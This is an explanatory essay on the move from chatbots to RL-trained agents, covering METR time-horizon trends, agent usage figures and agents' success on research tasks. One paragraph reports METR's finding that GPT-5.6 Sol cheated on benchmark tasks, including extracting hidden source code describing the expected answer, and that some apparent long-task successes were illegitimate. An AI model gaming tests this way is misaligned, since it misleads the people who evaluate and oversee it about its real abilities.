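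Silver and Sutton expected four changes. Agents would operate in one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. They would act on and observe the world directly, not only through dialogue. Their rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a student's exam results or a runner's heart rate, instead of from a person's opinion of a reply. And their planning would not have to resemble human reasoning.

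Agentic RL has delivered the direct action and much of the grounded reward. When a bug fix scores 1 or 0 based on the shop's tests, the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But each rollout ends, and the next one keeps only what training has put into the parameters. After release, that learning stops too. Silver and Sutton's stream is close to the continual learning that Liang considers unsolved. Agents also still reason mostly in words learned from people.

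The prediction about new knowledge looks much more likely to be right than it did in 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. But the model's success doesn't show that experience has replaced human data, because the model learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics before it practised.

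Sutton doesn't regard the idea as new. In a 2025 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called reinforcement learning "basic AI" and said the field is prone to bandwagons and fashions, with language models the current one. For Sutton, then, agents that learn from experience would return the field to its original problem.

### Agents before the agent era

The distinction between a system that informs and one that acts is older than ChatGPT. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern traces the term "tool AI" to a 2011 discussion between Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools, because people pay for finished work and because a system that chooses its own actions can learn more from them.

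OpenAI trained a language model to act in December 2021. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web in a text-only browser, follow links, scroll and save quotations before it wrote an answer. OpenAI first trained it on about 6,000 sessions of people using the same browser, then collected comparisons between answers, trained a reward model on them and tried RL. The best version generated 64 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. WebGPT therefore had tools, multi-step tasks, imitation and RL a year before ChatGPT, although its reward still came from human preference and it could only read the web.

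AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop with a goal, a memory and web access, without any additional training. It became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within weeks, but it often repeated itself or strayed from its task and seldom finished anything difficult. The idea of an agent and public enthusiasm for it already existed in 2023, but reliability came over the next three years, mostly through better models. AutoGPT and Claude Code run much the same loop, which suggests that the basic design of agents has continued while their performance has improved greatly.

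### One trend that sped up

The best long series on reliability comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

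Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs, so a model can finish a one-hour task in five minutes.

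In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since fallen. Ryan Greenblatt estimated it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). METR published its latest estimates on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about a working week, and the doubling time is 3.6 months.

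A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. At the old rate, a horizon of 50 minutes in March 2025 would have grown to about six hours by November 2026 instead of about forty. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reported the tenfold rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable part of computing budgets, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

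The series is good evidence for continuity because one smooth curve runs from GPT-2 through the chat models to today's agents, with no jump where a lab announced a new era. The curve began to steepen in 2024, before most labs said they were training agents, and the timing fits the arrival of reasoning models at least as well as the shift to agents. But performance can improve smoothly while methods change, as when computer chips improved steadily for decades while engineers replaced much of the technology used to make them.

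Part of the steepening may come from the way METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, while the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also tenfold, is much harder. METR put GPT-4 at about five minutes in 2023, and models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range over the following two years. That could have exaggerated progress in 2024, but it can't explain the growth since early 2025, which has all been above 30 minutes.

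Cheating also makes results on long tasks less reliable. In June 2026 METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. METR also wrote in its February 2026 progress report that models had nearly saturated its expanded set of tasks. The newest figures rest on longer tasks added since, so "about a week" is a rough estimate.

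Agents may be a cause of the faster trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Rundown AI reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and says that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. If that is right, the trend has sped up for a reason that hardly existed when models only chatted. METR had no controlled experiment to separate this cause from others, such as more chips.

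### The word "agent" and Karpathy's doubts

Many companies used the word "agent" for products that were not agents. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner accused software sellers of "agent washing", or renaming chatbots and older automation tools as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" also began as a marketing term, which John McCarthy and three colleagues used in a 1955 grant proposal to tie together several unrelated problems. Yet that label went on to attract money and students for seventy years, so a term that begins as marketing can still change what people work on.

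Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the best-known case against the hype in October 2025. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents, as the industry was calling 2025. He wanted an agent he could treat as an employee or an intern, and thought current ones lacked the intelligence, the computer skills and the ability to keep learning. He had just written nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT, mostly by hand because coding agents kept misunderstanding what he wanted. He also disliked RL itself, because a single score at the end gives so little information about a long attempt.

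Karpathy changed his view of coding agents after about three months. In January 2026 he wrote that the share of his coding he gave to agents had risen from about 20% in November to about 80% in December. A few weeks earlier, Willison had described the models of late 2025 as an inflection point, where a small improvement suddenly made much harder problems manageable. Karpathy's complaint about continual learning still applies.

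OpenAI's "automated research intern" is harder to judge. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built one, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee. An employee's job is harder than the intern's, though, because an employee has to work out what the assignment should be.

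### How much work goes to agents

Chat still has far more users than agents do. In November 2025 OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that most of the world thought of AI as chatbots and better search. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 1.6 million for Codex, a ratio of about 560 to one. ChatGPT also contains agents, so these figures don't fully separate chat from agents, and the ratio has probably fallen since because Codex has had most of a year to grow. Critics still focus on chatbots too. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), published in May, treats the chatbot as the dominant "paradigm" and proposes alternatives.

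Revenue gives a different picture. When Anthropic raised money in February 2026, it reported annualized revenue of $14 billion, including more than $2.5 billion, or about 18%, from Claude Code. The share from agents must have been larger, because other companies also pay Anthropic by the token to run agents they have built on Claude.

Agents look even more important when usage is measured in tokens. A study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's traffic to more than half during 2025. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and not all programming involves an agent. Token counts also overstate how much agents are used, because agents reread so much text.

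The most striking figures are the labs' own figures for how long their agents work. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In October the daily average was 5.7 such days per researcher, according to The Rundown AI. The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices, up from just over $600 in August. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. However, running time measures only activity, since an agent stuck in a loop adds as much to it as one solving a problem.

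For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records and had Claude rate how far each kind of work was automated. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude rated its own contribution, so the rise is more convincing than the exact level. AI labs are also about the most favourable workplace for agents.

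### What agents finish and what they don't

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finished a researcher's task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
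| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | Not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | Not given | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the model. The success rate would rise even with the same model if they learned to keep the tasks it was bound to fail, and would understate the model's improvement if they began giving it harder ones.

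These results look poor beside METR's. A horizon of a working week means that an agent succeeds half the time at tasks of about forty hours, but OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time at tasks of two to four hours. Differences between the two measures explain some of the gap. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a way to score the result, while a researcher's request often leaves out things that a colleague would know. OpenAI also counts only work done without intervention, and in its September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. Yao had complained of much the same mismatch between tests and work.

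Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the mismatch is fundamental. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily checked tasks, so they would miss this gap. In their project's first trials, frontier agents wrote papers based on open-ended AI research, but expert reviewers rejected the papers. Faisal reports a similar split in METR's November results, where no model met the standard on work that depends on judgement.

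The argument fits how RL works, since developers can easily score code and mathematics but not the choice of which experiment to run. If it is right, agents have changed the standard of success only for tasks that a program can score. But OpenAI's results don't consistently follow that division. Agents failed three times out of four on code for serving a model, which is fairly easy to test, yet they usually managed to spot trouble in a training run, which takes some judgement. Kapoor and colleagues also offer only a first round of trials, which can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing.

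The Rundown AI reports that researchers at OpenAI still complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". But in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier agents for three months. Interviewees said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.
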